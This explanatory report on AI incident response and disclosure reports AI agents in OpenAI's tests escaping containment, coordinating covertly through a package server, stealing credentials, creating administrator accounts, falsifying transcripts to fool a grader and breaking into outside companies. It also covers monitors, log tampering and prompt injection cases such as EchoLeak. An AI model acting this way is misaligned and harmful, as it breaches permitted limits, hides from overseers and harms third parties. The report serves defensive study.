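A better starting point for judging how well OpenAI could keep its agents inside the test environment is 8 July. By then the agents had escaped from the rebuilt system, and OpenAI took 11.5 days to notice anything wrong.

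The May dates are less useful for measuring detection, because a team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity at about the time it began. The company was slow to act on what its staff already knew. The break-in at Hugging Face came about 45 days after the package server was first used to reach the internet, and about two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took over a machine underneath the test environment and created a new administrator account.

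In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used as a message board. They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six of the agents' programs. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outgoing traffic from the test environment. It eventually removed the package server from that environment. Staff saved the files from the outside account before deleting them, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster and its storage.

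Responders had to find all the accounts and stolen keys, because missing even one could have let agents back in. This had already happened on 19 July, when a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to give itself administrator access again.

OpenAI also had to shut down the models involved. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping all work with the family of research models responsible for most of the break-in and locking the weights. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, staff found that they had overlooked another version from the same family, which was still in use, and shut it down.

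Other users of the package software were exposed to the same weaknesses, so OpenAI reported them to the maker, JFrog. Willison counts eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for JFrog's updated version.

### Why earlier warnings did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two early signals, in late May and on 27 June. The outage on 5 July was a third. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which lists weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings as one of the causes.

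On 27 June, responders had most of the facts they needed to stop the test. The alert was about a program scanning machines across the research network. They traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI does not explain this advice in its report. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The staff may have been reassured to learn that the activity came from a hacking test, where some hacking is expected, but the test allowed agents to attack only their assigned targets, which did not include the package server.

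The leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although a team had seen agents using it in May and on-call staff had identified it eight days before 5 July. They therefore had to decide, without the most important evidence, whether to restart the tests.

OpenAI's rules for judging severity seem to have contributed. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories for safety and security incidents. A security team might see a fault in the package server, while researchers who study model behaviour might see a model cheating on a test. Neither description alone conveys that many agents were working together to get out. OpenAI has since decided to specify which teams must respond to such behaviour and who may stop a run, which suggests that this was unclear before.

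The response on 5 July was competent by ordinary standards. Within two days, staff had taken the server offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and told JFrog. But they treated the incident as a compromised server, when part of the cause was in the models. The main model had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and OpenAI later found that the model's training had rewarded some similar behaviour.

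The repair may have looked successful at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But agents found another route at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair had blocked the old route without changing the models' tendency to look for a new one.

Pressure to release models on time may also have played a part. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to the newspaper, two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to meet release dates. The newspaper saw messages containing the warnings, but relied on anonymous workers for the claim that no new protections followed. Their account would explain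 why the tests lacked better monitoring, but not why on-call staff let a particular run continue on 27 June.

The outside researchers who studied the agents' behaviour for OpenAI did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the explanation of these decisions rests mainly on OpenAI's account.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI uses other models to check its agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of dangerous behaviour. Before the incident, it did this for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for the evaluations that led to the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved.

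OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new pause rule, responders would have needed enough evidence to let it continue, and it would have stayed paused if they were unsure. They could hardly have called the alert false after confirming that agents were moving through the network.

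The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. If staff had used the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 to assess the alert, they would have paused the tests by 13:03. An effective pause could have prevented agents from reading the 956 secrets at about 14:43 and taking over the underlying machine at 15:59.

However, OpenAI describes the rule as applying to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. The company is separately preparing severity levels that cover both model behaviour and security signals, including attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Unless those levels come with a similar deadline, staff could again spend hours deciding what to do about a network alert.

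The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, since most alerts about rare events are false. As with the email assistants, however, a pause that does little harm can be worthwhile even when the alert is probably false. Pausing an evaluation delays research but does not interrupt a service for customers, so it should usually do much less harm than an intrusion at another company. Staff under pressure to meet a release date may weigh the delay against the risk differently, so it is important that the rule makes pausing the default.

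OpenAI has also changed its systems and training:

- It runs risky code in more isolated virtual machines, with two separate layers of network controls.
- It is adding tripwires and more sensors, and building tools to stop every test of a given type at once.
- It is training models to report a broken or impossible task, or stop safely, instead of looking for forbidden ways to finish it.
- It paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

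Most of these measures reduce the need for someone to interpret an early signal correctly. Several, including automatic shutdown, were unfinished when OpenAI announced them, so the 30-minute rule still depends on people being able to find and stop every affected run.

### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day" before the models broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it with hindsight.

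The agents often described what they were doing in plain words. One of them, while considering whether to use a leaked Hugging Face token, wrote "This is arguably unauthorized". A monitor would also have had many chances to notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each of 50 agents would have had a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of catching at least one. The true figure would be lower if the agents reasoned in similar ways, because a monitor that missed one would be more likely to miss the others.

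Some agents tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. For its review of past runs, it adjusted the monitor to catch more of the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. OpenAI does not say to what extent its current monitor includes these adjustments. If it does include them, success in a test on the same incident would show that the monitor can recognise this escape, but not how well it would recognise a different one.

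OpenAI has also not published the monitor's false positive rate. The rate matters because, according to Wijk and colleagues, the company launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 20,000 harmless runs would produce 20 false alarms.

A day's warning might also have come too late for others. The agents regained internet access more than three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, they ran code inside an application that a third party hosted on Modal, a cloud computing service. Had the page come exactly 24 hours before the Hugging Face break-in, it would have arrived about 20 hours after that intrusion on Modal.

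Finally, a page can prevent a break-in only if staff act on it. Two weeks before this one, staff had an alert and a largely correct explanation, but they let the test continue. The claim therefore depends on the new pause rule as much as on the new monitor.

A stronger test would keep the monitor's settings fixed, try it on kinds of escape that weren't used to design it, and count false alarms on ordinary runs. Apollo Research did something similar for Claude Code when it inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real work. OpenAI could do the same with its own evaluations and include drills to check whether staff pause a run within 30 minutes.

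## What records to keep and how to write the incident report

Hugging Face reconstructed the July intrusion partly from logs that happened to survive on a sandbox the intruder had used. An operator can depend less on luck by deciding beforehand which records to keep, who writes them and how long to store them.

### The evidence an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the possible causes of an incident, then the evidence for each. System factors are choices developers made in building the agent, such as its training data or a weak input filter. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a hostile web page or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handles its input, such as treating a stranger's text as an order from its user. A single prompt injection can involve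 all three, and each suggests a different repair.

The table lists the main evidence, most of it from their recommendations.

| Evidence | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the software around it | To group incidents with the same cause, and to rerun the right system |
| Standing instructions, with a log of changes | To check whether a recent change introduced the fault |
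| Settings, such as the degree of randomness | To repeat the run under the same conditions |
| The user's request and every retrieved document | To find the hostile text |
| The model's written reasoning | To see how it interpreted that text |
| Tool calls, with their results and errors | To establish what the agent did and what it learned |
| The state of memory and tools before and after | To find what the attack changed |
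| Permissions, and how the agent obtained them | To work out what the attack could have reached |
| Times and session numbers | To put events from different systems in order |

In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as hostile and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning, which the advisories did not include. The reasoning would still be imperfect evidence, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

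The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to keep the model's raw output, since the same input may produce a different answer next time. It also advises them to track which user inputs become training data, because otherwise an operator could clean up an attack and then train the next model on the hostile text.

An incident report should include only some of these records. Ezell and colleagues would include version numbers, descriptions of the tools and redacted extracts from the logs. They would have developers keep the full logs and give them to investigators on request.

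### How hashes protect a log

An attacker who takes over a system may edit its logs, and so may an operator with something to hide. A common protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In the design described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

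SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and hₙ is the fingerprint of entry n. If someone changes entry 40, its stored fingerprint no longer matches its contents. If they recompute that fingerprint, entry 41 no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint too, which they can't do without the secret key used in the calculation.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a keyed chain. The researchers edited, deleted, reordered or forged entries in 500 trials, and the chain exposed the tampering every time. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program works.

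Someone can still cut off the end of the log, because the remaining entries form a valid chain. An administrator who controls both the log and the key can also rewrite everything from a chosen point onward. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material, gives the usual remedy, which is for the operator to regularly deposit the latest fingerprint and the number of entries with an outside party. Nobody can then secretly change entries made before the last deposit, so hourly deposits leave at most about an hour of entries exposed.

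An attacker who controls the source of the log entries can still record false ones with valid fingerprints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach, assumes that nobody trusts the logging program. Auditors require the program to prove that recorded events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what they saw before, but neither proof shows that an entry was true when it was written.

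### Why a second record matters

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed all 28 falsifications.

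Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, the harness rejects it and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, this fault or a similar one left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

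Comparing a log with a separate record of the same run detects alterations much better than reading the log carefully. In one study, researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The original rules for comparing logs with the separate record flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs before the researchers added exceptions. On a later set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, so longer runs may be harder to check.

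For an email assistant, the mail server can provide the second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's log lists three external emails and passes every integrity check, while the mail server lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Another record, such as the identity of the program that sent the email, would show which of these happened.

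Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a click on "approve" from permission to act. If an agent asks for approval to send an email and its own interface records the click, the log shows that someone using that account confirmed something, but not that the person approved that particular recipient and attachment. A separate server can record the recipient and attachment before the email is sent. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

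### Evidence and privacy

A second log makes the privacy problem worse, because it may hold another copy of the same confidential messages. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing decoy passwords and links. Third parties later used some of these passwords and links. Dragos found evidence of compromised providers, unauthorised access to prompts and careless handling of data.

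Operators can limit the risk by deleting logs quickly, but some incidents take longer to come to light. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. The January 2026 incident in Anthropic's security tests surfaced only after about seven months.

There are several compromises:

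- **Different time limits.** Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent can make purchases or handles dangerous subjects, and extending the limit when someone suspects an incident.
- **Encryption with selective access.** The system described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of every event and lets the operator reveal them one event at a time.
- **Erasing contents but keeping fingerprints.** The *aiAuthZ* system deletes old contents while the hash chain still verifies. An investigator can then confirm that the system allowed an action, but can no longer read the text that led to it.
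- **Fewer fields in the second log.** Zhao and colleagues would keep only what someone needs to check a claim. For an email, that might be the recipient, the time and a fingerprint of the attachment.

Fingerprints are not always anonymous. If the original text was a phone number, for example, someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

### A playbook that software can read

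A playbook is a prepared set of steps for a particular kind of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends writing playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that security software can read and partly carry out. A CACAO playbook includes:

- its purpose, author, version, priority and severity
- the steps, with conditions, loops and steps that run in parallel
- the commands for each step, which may be code or instructions to a person
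- who or what carries out each command, and on which system
- the login details those commands need, which the format defines separately so that several steps can reuse them
- rules about who may see the playbook, and a digital signature that exposes changes

The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection begins by scanning user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack patterns. If it finds one, the next step depends on where the hostile text was:

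| Location of the hostile text | Response |
|---|---|
| The user's input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts |
| Retrieved web content | Filter, re-rank or remove the document |
| The agent's configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

The playbook then alerts the security team with a trace of the events, and records the details in an incident register.

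For the email assistant, this sequence would leave serious gaps. A hostile email most closely resembles retrieved content, so the playbook would filter the email, but the assistant could still send mail. The playbook has no step for checking what the assistant has already sent or whether it has saved a false note, although the Coalition has a separate playbook for poisoned memory. The playbook might also remove the hostile document before anyone has copied it.

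That last gap conflicts with the Coalition's own advice to make forensic copies before containment. Matsuoka and Dehghantanha put containment first, but much of the disagreement is about what counts as containment. The Coalition includes clearing an agent's memory, which can destroy evidence. An operator can safely withdraw an agent's permission to send mail before copying anything, because doing so destroys no evidence.

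The sample also uses a playbook type ("incident-response") and a step type ("decision") that are not in the framework's own lists. Operators should treat the sample as a draft to adapt and test.

### Japan's framework: seeing and controlling

A playbook is of little use if the operator cannot carry out its steps. The Japan AI Safety Institute proposes a framework called AI-IRS (AI Incident Response System), which rates a system on observability (how well the operator can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how well the operator can stop or change it).

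| | Operator can control it | Operator cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator can see what it is doing** | Staff can stop just the faulty part | Staff can watch the attack but not contain it |
| **Operator cannot see what it is doing** | Staff may have to shut down far more than necessary | Staff can neither understand nor stop it |

The institute illustrates this with an invented call centre. One company supplies the language model, another adapts it, and a third connects it to a list of common questions. Hidden instructions in that list make the assistant tell customers that all returns are free. In the version without AI-IRS, none of the companies can trace the change, and the project goes back to a trial. In the version with AI-IRS, monitoring detects the edited list and switches the assistant to a safe copy.

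These two imagined outcomes illustrate why one company's logs may not be enough, but they do not show how well the framework works. The institute recommends recording the sources, prompt and context behind each answer, and sharing information about components along the supply chain. The Coalition's playbooks help staff decide what to do next, while AI-IRS helps them check beforehand whether they will be able to do it.

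### Writing the incident report

A good report lets someone who was not there follow what happened and check whether the company has fixed the problem. The Coalition recommends holding the review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and giving every change an owner and a deadline. The table shows a short completed report on the invented attack described earlier, in which one hostile email caused two of a company's email assistants to leak invoices.

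| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Friday 2 October: an assistant reads the email and saves a false note. Monday 5 October: the leak starts at 09:00. Staff stop the first assistant at 09:40 and all the others at 10:30. Thursday 8 October: full service resumes. |
| How staff found it | A detector flagged attachments going to an unfamiliar address at 09:20. Staff found the second leak only by tracing the note. |
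| What the attacker reached | 19 invoices, some with suppliers' bank details. The mail server's log matches the assistants' logs. Both assistants could also read everything in their users' inboxes. |
| Cause | The assistants could save instructions from outside emails as notes and share them with one another. |
| What failed | No rule blocked attachments to unapproved addresses. The alert waited 20 minutes for an analyst. The first response left the second assistant running. |
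| What is unknown | Who sent the email, and whether anyone has used the bank details. |
| Changes | 5 October: code now blocks such attachments (head of development, done). 16 October: assistants stop saving notes from outside emails (head of development). 30 October: alerts about outgoing attachments page the analyst on duty (head of security). |

The report should measure the time to detect from both possible starting points. Staff recognised the attack 40 minutes after the first invoice left, but nearly three days after the assistant saved the false note. Giving only the 40-minute figure would hide that nobody was checking new memories.

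The incident report also needs to give the reasons for important decisions. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives detailed times but not the reason on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, so readers cannot judge whether the new rules address that reason.

### Blameless reviews and responsibility

In a blameless review, staff look for weaknesses in systems and procedures and do not punish people for honest mistakes. An analyst who expects punishment may leave out that they saw an alert and dismissed it. The company then loses the chance to learn why the alert looked harmless. Blaming the analyst also does not make the alert clearer for the next person who sees it.

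A blameless review can hide who was responsible. A report might describe "insufficient weekend cover" without revealing that an executive had rejected a request to pay for it. Everyone then agrees to improve the process, and the executive never has to defend the decision. People outside the company are even less likely to learn about it.

The Coalition's sample division of roles adds to this risk by making the incident commander, who leads the response, accountable for the final report and having AI engineers write it. These people know the most about the incident, but they may have to judge their own decisions. Someone who took no part in the response could lead the review for serious incidents.

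Ezell and colleagues describe a method that aviation investigators use, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers working conditions, supervision and the organisation itself as well as the immediate mistake. Reviewers who use these levels can record when and why the head of security rejected weekend cover, without treating the analyst as the cause. They can identify people by role, and the company can handle deliberate misconduct separately.

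### Public collections of incidents

Public collections let developers learn from attacks on other companies, but they contain much less than an internal report. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles, so they lack the logs, system details and tool information that Ezell and colleagues want. A label such as "privacy" may help a reader find similar cases, but it doesn't explain them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two self-driving car accidents that could end up in the same category, even though one happened after unexpected braking and the other after the car misread a stop sign.

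The OECD has also published a common reporting framework, a set of questions that organisations and governments can use to make their reports easier to compare. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a confidential exchange where organisations can share technical details anonymously. Companies may share more there than they would in public, but outsiders cannot check most of it.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list that grades its evidence. It mainly covers attacks that criminals carried out with the help of AI, which may have nothing to do with an AI system as the target. Each grade describes how strong the evidence is that the attacker used AI:

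| Grade | Typical evidence | Entries on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The victim, the AI provider, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and gives evidence | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it, for example from the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | The evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker | 33 |

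An entry can be marked "confirmed" without a check by a second party. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries have fewer than two. In many cases, only the AI provider or the victim may have the evidence. Miessler (2026), who introduces the list in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, expects it to contain errors and omissions and asks readers to send corrections.

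| Resource | Who supplies the information | Who checks it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public, mostly through news articles | Its editors | Internal logs and unpublicised incidents |
| OECD's common framework | Whoever fills in the questions | Whoever collects the answers | It is not itself a collection of incidents |
| MITRE's exchange | Organisations, in confidence | MITRE | Public access to most details |
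| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Published reports and readers' corrections | The people who run it | Most attacks on AI systems, and attacks nobody reported |

None of these can show how often attacks happen. The number of entries is roughly

entries = N × d × r × c

where N is the number of incidents, d the share that someone detects, r the share of those that someone makes public, and c the share of those that the collection includes. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks may well have increased, but better detection or more interest from journalists would also raise the count.

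Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be missing than others. A journalist can easily report a chatbot that insults customers in public, while a poisoned memory may leave no visible sign. Attackers who use a commercial AI service leave records with its provider, but those who run an open model on a private computer do not. Developers can therefore use these collections to find attacks worth testing against, but should not assume that an attack is rare because few cases are listed.

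## How outside researchers disclose attacks that work

A researcher who finds a working attack on someone else's AI system has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. A criminal may find the same weakness before the developer fixes it, or learn about it from the researcher's report.

### The choices in ordinary software security

A researcher who reports a working attack only to the AI system's maker gives attackers no help, but the maker then has little reason to hurry and customers don't know about the danger. Publishing all the details immediately warns everyone, but attackers can use them until a fix is ready. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker first and the public later, once a fix is ready or an agreed delay has passed.

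The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The software's maker has 90 days to fix the problem. If it does, Project Zero waits 30 more days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes when the 90 days are up. Security Affairs' *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* describes how Google added the 30 days in 2021.

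In July 2025, Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial that adds an earlier step to disclosure. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team now publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) is ambivalent about the change. Customers can press the maker for a fix, but attackers also learn which product is worth examining.

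Makers usually meet the deadline. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero reported around the start of 2020 that makers were fixing 97.7% of the vulnerabilities within 90 days. That figure has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the deadline contributed.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence from a 2010 study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. The study compared how quickly software makers released patches with and without public disclosure, using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes vulnerability reports to makers. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. The researchers did not choose at random which vulnerabilities became public, so other differences between the two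 groups may explain part of the effect.

Even an effect of this size does not justify publishing everything at once. Suppose attackers do q harm per day while a vulnerability is secret and r per day once it is public, and a secret vulnerability takes T days to fix on average. If the chance of a patch is the same every day, a public one takes about T / 2.5 days. Immediate publication then reduces the total harm only if

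r × T / 2.5 < q × T, or r < 2.5q

If publishing an attack makes such attacks ten times as common, it does more harm than the faster patch prevents. Setting a deadline for publication can avoid this problem, because the maker hurries to finish the patch while the details are still secret.

### Why AI attacks fit these rules badly

One attack may work on many providers' systems. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way to guess the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the data sent. The researchers notified 28 language model providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers published in November.

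Waiting for all 28 providers to act would have kept every provider's customers uninformed until the slowest one was done, but publishing exposed the customers of providers that had done nothing. Diligent providers would reduce this problem but not remove it. If each of 28 providers had an independent 97.7% chance of meeting a deadline, the chance that all of them would meet it is only about 52% (0.977²⁸).

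It is also hard to say when a maker has fixed an AI system. If a prompt injection worked in 60% of tries before retraining and works in 5% afterwards, the maker may consider the problem fixed and the researcher may not. Under its 2020 rules, Project Zero adds details of an incomplete fix to the existing report, which may already be public, and grants no new deadline. If researchers applied this rule strictly to language models, they could end up publishing new attack variants that still work.

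The two sides could instead agree on a target in advance, such as fewer than one success in 100 tries on a stated set of variants. A public test at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference worked similarly. Longpre and colleagues write that participants received a description of the model's purpose and limits, submitted statistical evidence of flaws and could take disputes to an independent panel.

The severity of an attack can depend on the user's settings. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email and documents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold rated the weakness as high severity by default, but critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

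### EchoLeak, from report to publication

EchoLeak, the vulnerability that let a hostile email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented case of coordinated disclosure. The dates come from *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

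| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Researchers at Aim Security build a working attack and report it privately to Microsoft |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves the catalogue number it later gives to EchoLeak |
| April | Microsoft attempts a fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and installs a full fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Security publish |

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for this kind of problem. Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new type of vulnerability to them. Aim waited for the full fix before publishing.

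A 90-day deadline would have expired between 1 April and 1 May, depending on the day of the report. Aim would probably have published a working attack before the fix was ready, although Microsoft might have worked faster under a deadline. An early notice like Project Zero's would have let customers decide whether to keep using Copilot with sensitive files, but it would also have drawn attackers' attention to the product.

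Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak before the fix, so it is a vulnerability rather than a known incident. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had defences against such attacks, including a classifier for injected instructions, but Aim's email got past them.

EchoLeak's CVE entry also shows how poorly the CVE system fits AI services. A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for a vulnerability. Security staff normally use it to check whether they run an affected version and need a patch. EchoLeak's entry gives no version number, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers. Its one-sentence description doesn't mention email or hidden text. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The scores differ partly because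 only Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component.

Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824*, its entry for a later vulnerability in the same product, that users don't need to do anything and that it issued the number for transparency. A shared name for a vulnerability is still useful to researchers and customers. A jailbreak that works to varying degrees on several companies' models is harder to catalogue, because there may be no single faulty product and no version entirely free of the problem.

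### What makers accept and pay for

Many AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Of these, 40% offered bounties and 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI vulnerability.

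| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but the pattern makes sense for companies used to ordinary security. A prompt injection usually harms a customer, whereas Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the attacker's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible. But a jailbreak can also harm people outside the session, such as the victims of someone who obtains instructions for a weapon.

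The main developers have drawn the line in different places. The following terms date from 2024 to early 2026, and companies revise them often.

| Developer | Treatment of attacks on AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Takes security reports through a public programme; launched an invitation-only bounty for jailbreaks that work across many topics |
| Google | Pays for model theft and three of its four types of prompt attack; sends reports of forbidden content to other channels |
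| Meta | Accepts some AI vulnerabilities, but excludes problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently |
| Microsoft | Pays for AI vulnerabilities and rates them on a separate severity scale |
| OpenAI | Pays for security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interface; takes reports about model behaviour through a separate form, without payment |

Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that problems in a model's behaviour are not separate faults that the company can fix directly. That may be a good reason not to pay for each example, but OpenAI still needs the reports to find patterns.

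Secrecy terms differ too. Longpre and colleagues found that the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered a route to public disclosure, but OpenAI's form for harmful content did not. Ten companies in the study by Piao and colleagues ran private bounties, whose scope only invited researchers could see. OpenAI went further in a 2025 contest to jailbreak its ChatGPT agent on biological questions, requiring a non-disclosure agreement that covered the prompts, answers and findings. Secrecy is easy to defend for answers that might help someone make a weapon, but extending it to the findings prevents participants from telling the public even how often they succeeded.

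### A standard report, legal protection and shared warnings

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report for AI flaws, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected. Its definition of "flaw" includes harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker, such as discrimination.

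Longpre and colleagues have created a standard form, FLARE-AI, for reporting flaws in AI systems. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. FLARE-AI requires six fields and allows up to 30. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. Reporters can download the completed report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once.

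AI developers need details that existing reporting forms often leave out. For a flaw in Claude, these include the version, the mode and whether the researcher used the website, the API or another company's product. The reporting system FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

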